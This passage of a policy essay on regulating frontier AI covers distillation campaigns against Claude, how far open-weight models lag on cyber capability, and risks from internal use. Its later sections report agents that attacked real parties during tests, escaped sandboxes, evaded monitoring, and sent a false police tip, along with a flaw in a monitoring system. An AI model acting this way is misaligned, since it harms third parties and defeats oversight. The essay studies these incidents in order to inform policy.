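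Fine-tuning services could judge the dataset as a whole. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method where a language model reads sample rows and an auditor's report, then predicts whether fine-tuning on the data would cause broad misalignment. A second step uses the forecast to remove rows based on whether training on many similar rows would contribute to the problem. This is a better test than whether a row looks harmful, but it might still miss the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues describe, in which many rows of the same kind have no effect until someone adds rows of a different kind.

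### From many accounts to a trained copy

Distillation is a standard technique, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider first needs a large number of answers. The copier writes prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as coding or planning, sends them to the stronger model and stores the replies. It then fine-tunes its own model to make each stored reply more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a reply with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the training minimises

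$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{copy}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This is ordinary next-token training on text generated by the stronger model. The copier can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers or to generate training tasks for it.

Distillation doesn't copy the provider's classifiers, since they are separate programs. The copied model learns to refuse only if the copier leaves refused requests in the training data, and the copier has good reason to delete them. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding that hidden traits can pass from one model to another through unrelated text, but only if both started from the same initial weights. A rival that built its own base model would therefore be unlikely to pick up Claude's caution by accident.

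Distillation is visible because it requires so many answers. A single account that sent millions of prompts would stand out, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Copiers therefore buy access from resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network with more than 20,000 accounts open at once. The network mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

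### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Software agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
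| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A per-account limit low enough to stop the copying would also have inconvenienced many honest customers. Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts. The accounts it links to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic also matched technical data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

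Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. So if Anthropic has identified the right company, the copying was an organised part of MiniMax's development work.

That identification rests on Anthropic's word. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each case and lists the right kinds of evidence, but it hasn't released the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies, and it uses the disclosure to defend restrictions on chip sales to China, which it has long supported.

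Other American developers reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been finding ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The reports make it more likely that distillation is widespread, though they don't confirm Anthropic's figures.

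Money is not much of an obstacle. As an illustration, suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, or 32 billion in all. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, this would cost

$$\frac{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$50 = \$1.6 \text{ million}$$

plus a smaller amount for the prompts, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. Stricter identity checks would make the accounts more expensive, but if each of the 24,000 cost an extra $50, that would only add $1.2 million. Checks help more by making the accounts slower to replace and easier to link.

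### Fable 5's distillation classifier

Most of Anthropic's early countermeasures targeted accounts. The company tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers used most. It also began sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. With Fable 5, it added the distillation classifier, which sent flagged requests to the fallback model.

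This classifier's task is harder than detecting weapons requests. A request to make a nerve agent is suspicious by itself, but in Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also want. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built detectors for signs that appear in a single exchange, such as an attempt to get the model to write out its reasoning step by step, but it has to compare traffic across accounts to find the rest.

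Resellers complicate the comparison because many people's requests can arrive under one customer's name. Since November, Google has let resellers tag requests with an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one user without cutting off the whole project. Honest resellers have good reason to do this, but the networks Anthropic describes exist to hide their users and would not supply truthful identifiers.

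The fallback is also less effective against copying than against weapons, because a copier can still train on answers from Opus 4.8, a very capable model. The notice users get with each fallback also lets a copier discard the weaker answers. An outright refusal would give the copier nothing, but it would be much worse for a company that was mistaken for a copier because it was testing the model with thousands of similar questions. Anthropic gave no catch rate or false-positive rate for this classifier at launch.

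In February, Anthropic was also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. How much this can achieve is unclear, because much of what makes an answer useful to a reader, such as a clear explanation, also makes it useful for training.

### What harmless answers give away

Anthropic lists coding, reasoning and tool use as targets of the three campaigns, but no weapons skills, so a classifier for biological or chemical weapons would have had little to flag. But a model that gets better at chemistry in general probably also gets better at dangerous chemistry. Even if a gate blocks every harmful answer, a copier can learn the general ability from the millions of harmless answers it releases.

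Kaunismaa and colleagues measured this, and found that open models trained on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry ability, while safeguards cut the gain by only about a third. The gap here is the difference between the open model before training and a frontier model without safeguards:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{copy} - \text{original open model}}{\text{frontier model} - \text{original open model}}$$

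A result of 40% therefore means the copy was clearly more dangerous than the original open model but still well short of the frontier model. By this measure, safeguards on answers slow the spread of a dangerous ability but don't contain it.

The exact figure is uncertain because another language model did the grading by comparing written procedures, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Chemical weapons experts agreed with the grader's choices 88% of the time, but it detected only about half of the serious mistakes that the researchers had planted in other answers. One wrong temperature or solvent can ruin a synthesis, so some of the measured gain may be useless in practice. The models are also old by now. Newer frontier models produced larger gains, and Kaunismaa and colleagues advise developers to repeat the measurement often.

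They also found that answers from distant subjects helped much less than answers from closely related ones, so defenders might only have to restrict a limited area around each danger. This finding also supports the design of Fable 5's launch filter. By sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic withheld both Fable 5's dangerous answers and the harmless ones most closely related to them. The narrower filter of August gave up some of this protection, but kept it in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where losing it would have mattered most.

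Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest putting advanced scientific abilities behind vetting or customer checks. These checks would help if they covered harmless chemistry too, but then students and ordinary laboratories would need approval for work that endangers nobody. The researchers also want developers of open models to test how dangerous their models could become after training on the best available answers, as well as how dangerous they are when released.

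### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the accused companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It concludes that this progress is not evidence against export controls on chips, because the companies relied on copying and because large-scale copying also needs advanced chips.

The volume of text suggests that distillation is only part of the explanation. At the same assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to about 26 billion tokens. A pre-training run on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a large recent model, would use almost 400 times as much. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be only 300 million tokens. The companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere, and they needed the engineers and computing power to build a base model good enough to learn from Claude's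 answers.

However, the volume of copied text is a poor measure of its value. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training but has a large effect on coding and reasoning, the areas where Anthropic says the copying was concentrated. A few hundred thousand well-chosen answers could save a rival months of work. The chemistry result is consistent with this, since the copies improved a great deal after fairly little training, although they did not catch up with the model they learned from.

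Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results, which only the accused companies can do. Until then, Anthropic's argument for export controls is difficult to test, because Anthropic can attribute fast progress in Chinese models to distillation and slow progress to the controls. The claim about chips is also only partly convincing. Pre-training a strong base model takes enormous computing power, but fine-tuning one on copied answers can take very little, so a chip shortage would do more to stop a company from building its own base model than from improving one that someone else has published.

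## Open weights and how much time gating buys

Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own or rented hardware, without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or logs. The developer has no account to close and can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

The weights contain one safeguard, the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. No provider inspects the fine-tuning data, and once one person has removed the refusals, others can download the altered copy.

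### What governments found in recent open models

Attackers may not even need to alter the weights. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times to get past the refusal.

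Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. They gave it 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. It did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

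Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a bigger step. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are consistent with these findings.

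The government evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI reported which questions GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked, but that doesn't show whether the model's answers would help anyone make a weapon.

### How far behind open models are

To estimate how far open models lag, researchers take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Lee and Barry (2026) did this for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

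AISI compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks like the one it later gave Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
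|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | Fable 5 | 177 days |

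These figures depend partly on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days by 3 December only because time passed. An attacker can use the model from the day of release, so the shorter figure better measures the head start. The same correction applies to GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay for the weights in mid-August. If Z.ai kept to that, attackers had the model about five months after its closed equivalents, rather than six or seven.

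The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. This is probably because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident. Open models may therefore be further behind in practice than public scores suggest.

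It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for models released through most of 2025, so its figures have fallen. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Distillation from closed models may partly explain why the lag is so short.

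### What a few months are worth

If open models catch up within months, a gate on a closed model can only delay attackers. AISI calls this delay "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues.

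How much a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders use it. As an illustration, suppose that a new closed model reveals flaws in many systems, and that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every $h$ months. If an open model catches up after $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$E = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

With $h = 3$ and a lag of 6.5 months, about 22% of the systems are still exposed when the open model arrives. With a lag of three months, 50% are. The table adds two slower rates of repair:

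| Lag | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 6 months | Half fixed every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 5 months | 31% | 56% | 87% |
| 6.5 months | 22% | 47% | 83% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 71% |

Only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters, so repairing systems twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lag. A government that can't slow foreign developers can still pay for faster repairs at hospitals and water companies.

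In practice, some systems never get an update because nobody maintains them or the manufacturer has closed. If 10% of systems are never updated and the rest follow the three-month pattern, a 6.5-month lag leaves about 30% exposed. Each more capable model also restarts the repair period, because it may find flaws that earlier models missed.

A public fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so it can help them until users install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A system therefore counts as repaired in the calculation only once the update is installed.

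### Why biology is different

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A vaccine for a new pathogen has to go through design, trials, manufacture and distribution, and nobody can start on it until the pathogen is identified. Even with exceptionally fast development, regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

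Another defence is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous pathogen. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so screening works well only when nearly every supplier in the world does it. Adoption that wide is likely to take years of negotiation and lawmaking.

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the consequence, assuming defenders close half of the remaining gaps every two years. After a lag of 6.5 months, 83% would still be open. A short delay that is valuable in cybersecurity may therefore achieve little in biology, where a gate has to hold for years to make much difference. This makes biology the strongest case for not publishing a model at all.

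That case is weaker because an attacker with the weights still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and the trial with novices described earlier found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Researchers also know less about how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology than in cyber, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* does cite an assessment covering both fields, though. In it, the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and found that it refused none of the risky ones.

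### What can still be controlled

Before publishing weights, a developer can test the model and decide whether to go ahead. Z.ai used its two-week delay for safety tests and gave selected security partners early access, a small version of the head start Anthropic gave Glasswing members. At the three-month repair rate, two weeks is enough to fix about 10% of the vulnerable systems.

A government can require such tests from developers within its jurisdiction and forbid them to release the weights if the results are bad, but it can't do this to a foreign company. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, and Moonshot still released them. The warning may have helped defenders prepare, but it didn't restrict access to the model.

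Tests can also miss what a model will be able to do later. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers have as long as they like to fine-tune a published model or give it better tools.

Licences restrain even fewer people. A developer can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for weapons or cyberattacks, which gives it grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms. An anonymous criminal will ignore the terms, and the developer would have to find the criminal to enforce them. Some developers set no such conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that places no limits on use.

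### Rules for the companies that host open models

Hosting companies offer more scope for control, because the largest open models don't fit on ordinary computers. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so it would take 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most people who want to use such a model therefore send their requests to a company that runs it on its own servers.

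A company that hosts an open-weight model can use the same gating tools as the developer of a closed model, including low-compute probes like Anthropic's, because it has access to the model's activations. A use-based mandate could require hosts to use these tools without regulating training, and it would apply equally to Chinese and American models on American servers.

The rule would have practical problems. A small hosting company may have no experts on pathogens or exploits, so a public body or a larger company might have to supply the classifiers. Customers also upload their own fine-tuned models, and the host would have to retest the probes on each one. Some businesses choose open models because they don't want anyone to keep their data. If hosts had to log every request, they would have more reason to run the models themselves.

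An ordinary user who wants a quick answer would probably meet the gate and stop there. A determined attacker has several ways around it:

- **Use a host abroad.** A company in a country without the rule can serve customers anywhere through the internet.
- **Rent bare chips.** The attacker installs the model on a rented server, and the cloud company sees how much computing power the customer uses but not the requests. A customer check on large rentals might catch this, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so it would also cover many ordinary businesses.
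- **Buy the hardware.** This is expensive for an individual but not for a state or a successful criminal group.
- **Wait for a smaller model.** Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

The last of these puts a rough limit on how much time host rules can add. If an open model catches up after 6.5 months but needs a server, and a version for home computers follows at 12 months, the rules give defenders up to 5.5 more months against attackers who can't get around them. At the three-month repair rate, the exposed share would fall from 22% to 6% in that time. That is a real gain, but not against the best-equipped attackers, who can do the most damage. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old and covers general performance, so the delay in cybersecurity might be shorter or longer.

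### The dispute over open release

Open models have large benefits, and AISI lists several. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their own tasks, pay only for computing, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, acknowledge that its abilities can also help defenders. A small security firm that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned away can use the model without anyone's approval.

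Open models also limit the power of a few companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to justify premium prices if businesses could get most of what they need from cheaper models they control. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to warn about open weights. Their warnings may still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on tests by public bodies.

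The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, whereas a developer who waits can still release them later. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm open models do, and the evidence on that is still mixed.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview openly in April. GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word. He also observed that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a browser flaw, for example, an attacker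 still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions have not come true yet. But GLM-5.3's release is a poor test of what a similar release would have done in April, because Glasswing members had spent almost five months finding flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. The lack of a disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September is consistent with open models doing some harm, though resold access to commercial models also contributed.

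Others think the debate about access is already over. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users and that organisations need to prepare. This seems right as a prediction about any particular ability. It is a weaker argument against gating, because organisations need time to prepare and gating the newest models gives them some.

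### Whether publication counts as deployment

Lawmakers could reasonably treat publishing a model's weights as offering all its capabilities to everyone, including people whom a use-based mandate bars from some of them. If a company may not sell unvetted customers help with exploits, it would be odd to let it give them the whole model. Similarly, the EU AI Act already counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market, and its exemptions for open models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

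If publishing weights counts as deployment, the mandate can forbid it while still letting the developer train the model and offer it as a gated service. Because the regulator can't know who will download the weights, it would have to judge models by what they can do, and would need tests before each release of a capable model. A ban on release may leave a company whose business is publishing weights with no reason to train the model, so the mandate could affect training even though it doesn't regulate it.

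A national ban would also miss many of the models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks. An American ban would have kept Ergo from defenders and businesses, while attackers could still have used a model that was better by Raschka's measure. But a general index can hide differences in particular skills, so a regulator would have to check whether Ergo was better at anything dangerous.

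If publishing a model's weights doesn't count as deployment, the mandate applies only to companies that host models and to the people who use them. A developer could then escape its duties by publishing the weights and leaving the hosting to others. Because the strictest rules would apply to companies that keep control of their models, the law would create an incentive to give up that control.

A compromise is to regulate when a developer may publish a model's weights. The regulator could allow release once defenders have had gated access for a set period, or once someone else has released an equally capable open model. The waiting period could be a few months for cybersecurity and much longer for biology. The second condition would spare domestic developers a pointless delay, but it would also let the least cautious foreign developer decide when everyone else may publish.

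## Dangers that arise before a model is released

If a use-based mandate takes effect only when a developer offers a model to customers, everything before that is unregulated. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often used it for its own projects. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI may arise inside AI companies, long before release. For example, a model with aims of its own might run itself on its developer's computers without permission, or try to corrupt its successor.

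### Models that companies keep for themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

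Restricting a model to internal use is the strictest possible gate for customers, but it doesn't limit what the model does inside the company. Anthropic conceded this in its reply to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Outsiders can't check the claims about loss of control because they come from anonymous employees, but several incidents the companies have disclosed make the claims more believable.

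Anthropic had already acknowledged one unreleased model in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, but said it was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Unlike a customer's agent, an agent that works for the developer may also have access to the company's code, its training data and the software that monitors other agents.

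In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A law limited to what developers offer customers would not apply to Model 2. California's SB 53 goes a little further. It requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper). This requirement keeps officials informed but doesn't let them forbid a use.

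### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with the models.

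AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), which leaves one affected run among the other 79.

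In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

No malicious customer was involved, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. A classifier might have stopped the attack, since it can block harmful actions whatever the user intended. But testers switch classifiers off to measure what a model can do without them. Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so the accident did not strictly happen before release, but developers and institutes run the same kind of test on unreleased models, and the danger is the same.

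Poor instructions may explain part of the behaviour. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulated copies and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

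Developers have had accidents of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped from their test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

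*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). Haiku is a small model that was already on the market, so a rule that covered only unreleased frontier models would not have applied.

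Better containment can prevent much of this without any change to training. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, which allowed most of the work to resume by October. In a September test of GPT-6 Astra, AISI had language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the newer Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

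### Discoveries too dangerous to publish

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so affected organisations have to switch to other methods. The new post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses.

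The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Screening customers' requests could not have prevented the danger, because the companies' own researchers were using the models. Anyone who obtained the researchers' notes could use the findings without a model.

Gating is still useful after such a discovery, because a similar model might rediscover the weakness for a customer. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards cover internal as well as commercial models, so the companies are in effect starting to gate their own staff's use in this field.

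The main argument for this research is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses affect their encryption.

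A government could try to control this kind of research directly. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, a December 2026 item on Digg, says the US National Security Agency also wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies announced no pause in their statement and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

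A pause would restrict what the companies do with their models without restricting training. But the ability to find such weaknesses probably comes largely from general mathematical skill, so each stronger model would likely be better at finding them.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes every gate, just like someone who downloads an open model. But theft can be worse than open release. The stolen model may be stronger than anything on the market, and defenders may have had no time to use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. A thief who took one of the developer's helpful-only models wouldn't have to remove the refusals.

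Weights are large, which gives the developer some protection. As an illustration, take a file of 1,400 gigabytes, the compressed size of Kimi K3. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it would take

$$\frac{1{,}400 \times 10^9 \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^9 \text{ bits per second}} = 11{,}200 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, it would take 13 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an insider who could change it or carry a disk out of the building.

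Current rules leave developers much discretion over how secure their models must be. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but doesn't set a technical minimum. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to specify which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 for its strongest models was meant to stop criminal groups, but not states that specifically target the company. States are also the thieves most likely to have the hardware and staff to make full use of the weights.

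Outside testing can give attackers another way into a developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised an evaluator's remote access might be able to steal weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors. They argue that it would be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and use its computers.

### Counting internal use as deployment

Supporters of a use-based mandate can reply that a developer that runs its own model is using it, so the law could count internal use as deployment. The developer would then have to monitor its own agents and limit their access, much as it does with customers. Enforcement would be harder because outsiders normally can't see what happens inside the company.

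Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. Regulators already use on-site inspection for nuclear plants, banks and meat production. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents may do, and whether its models behave as intended. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

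In one of two early trials, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. An outsider who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

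In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. The trials show that embedded assessment can find real faults, but that a company can make it much less useful by limiting access.

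The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised assessors employee-like access in September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies that accept them risk bad publicity and lawsuits that companies without assessors avoid. Requiring assessments of every company could remove this disadvantage. The findings would also need to carry weight in companies' decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may otherwise achieve little.

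A mandate that covered internal use would help with all four dangers, but to different degrees:

| Danger | What the mandate could require | What would still need authority over training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Monitoring, limits on agents' access, bans on particular uses | Stopping a company from training a model it can't control |
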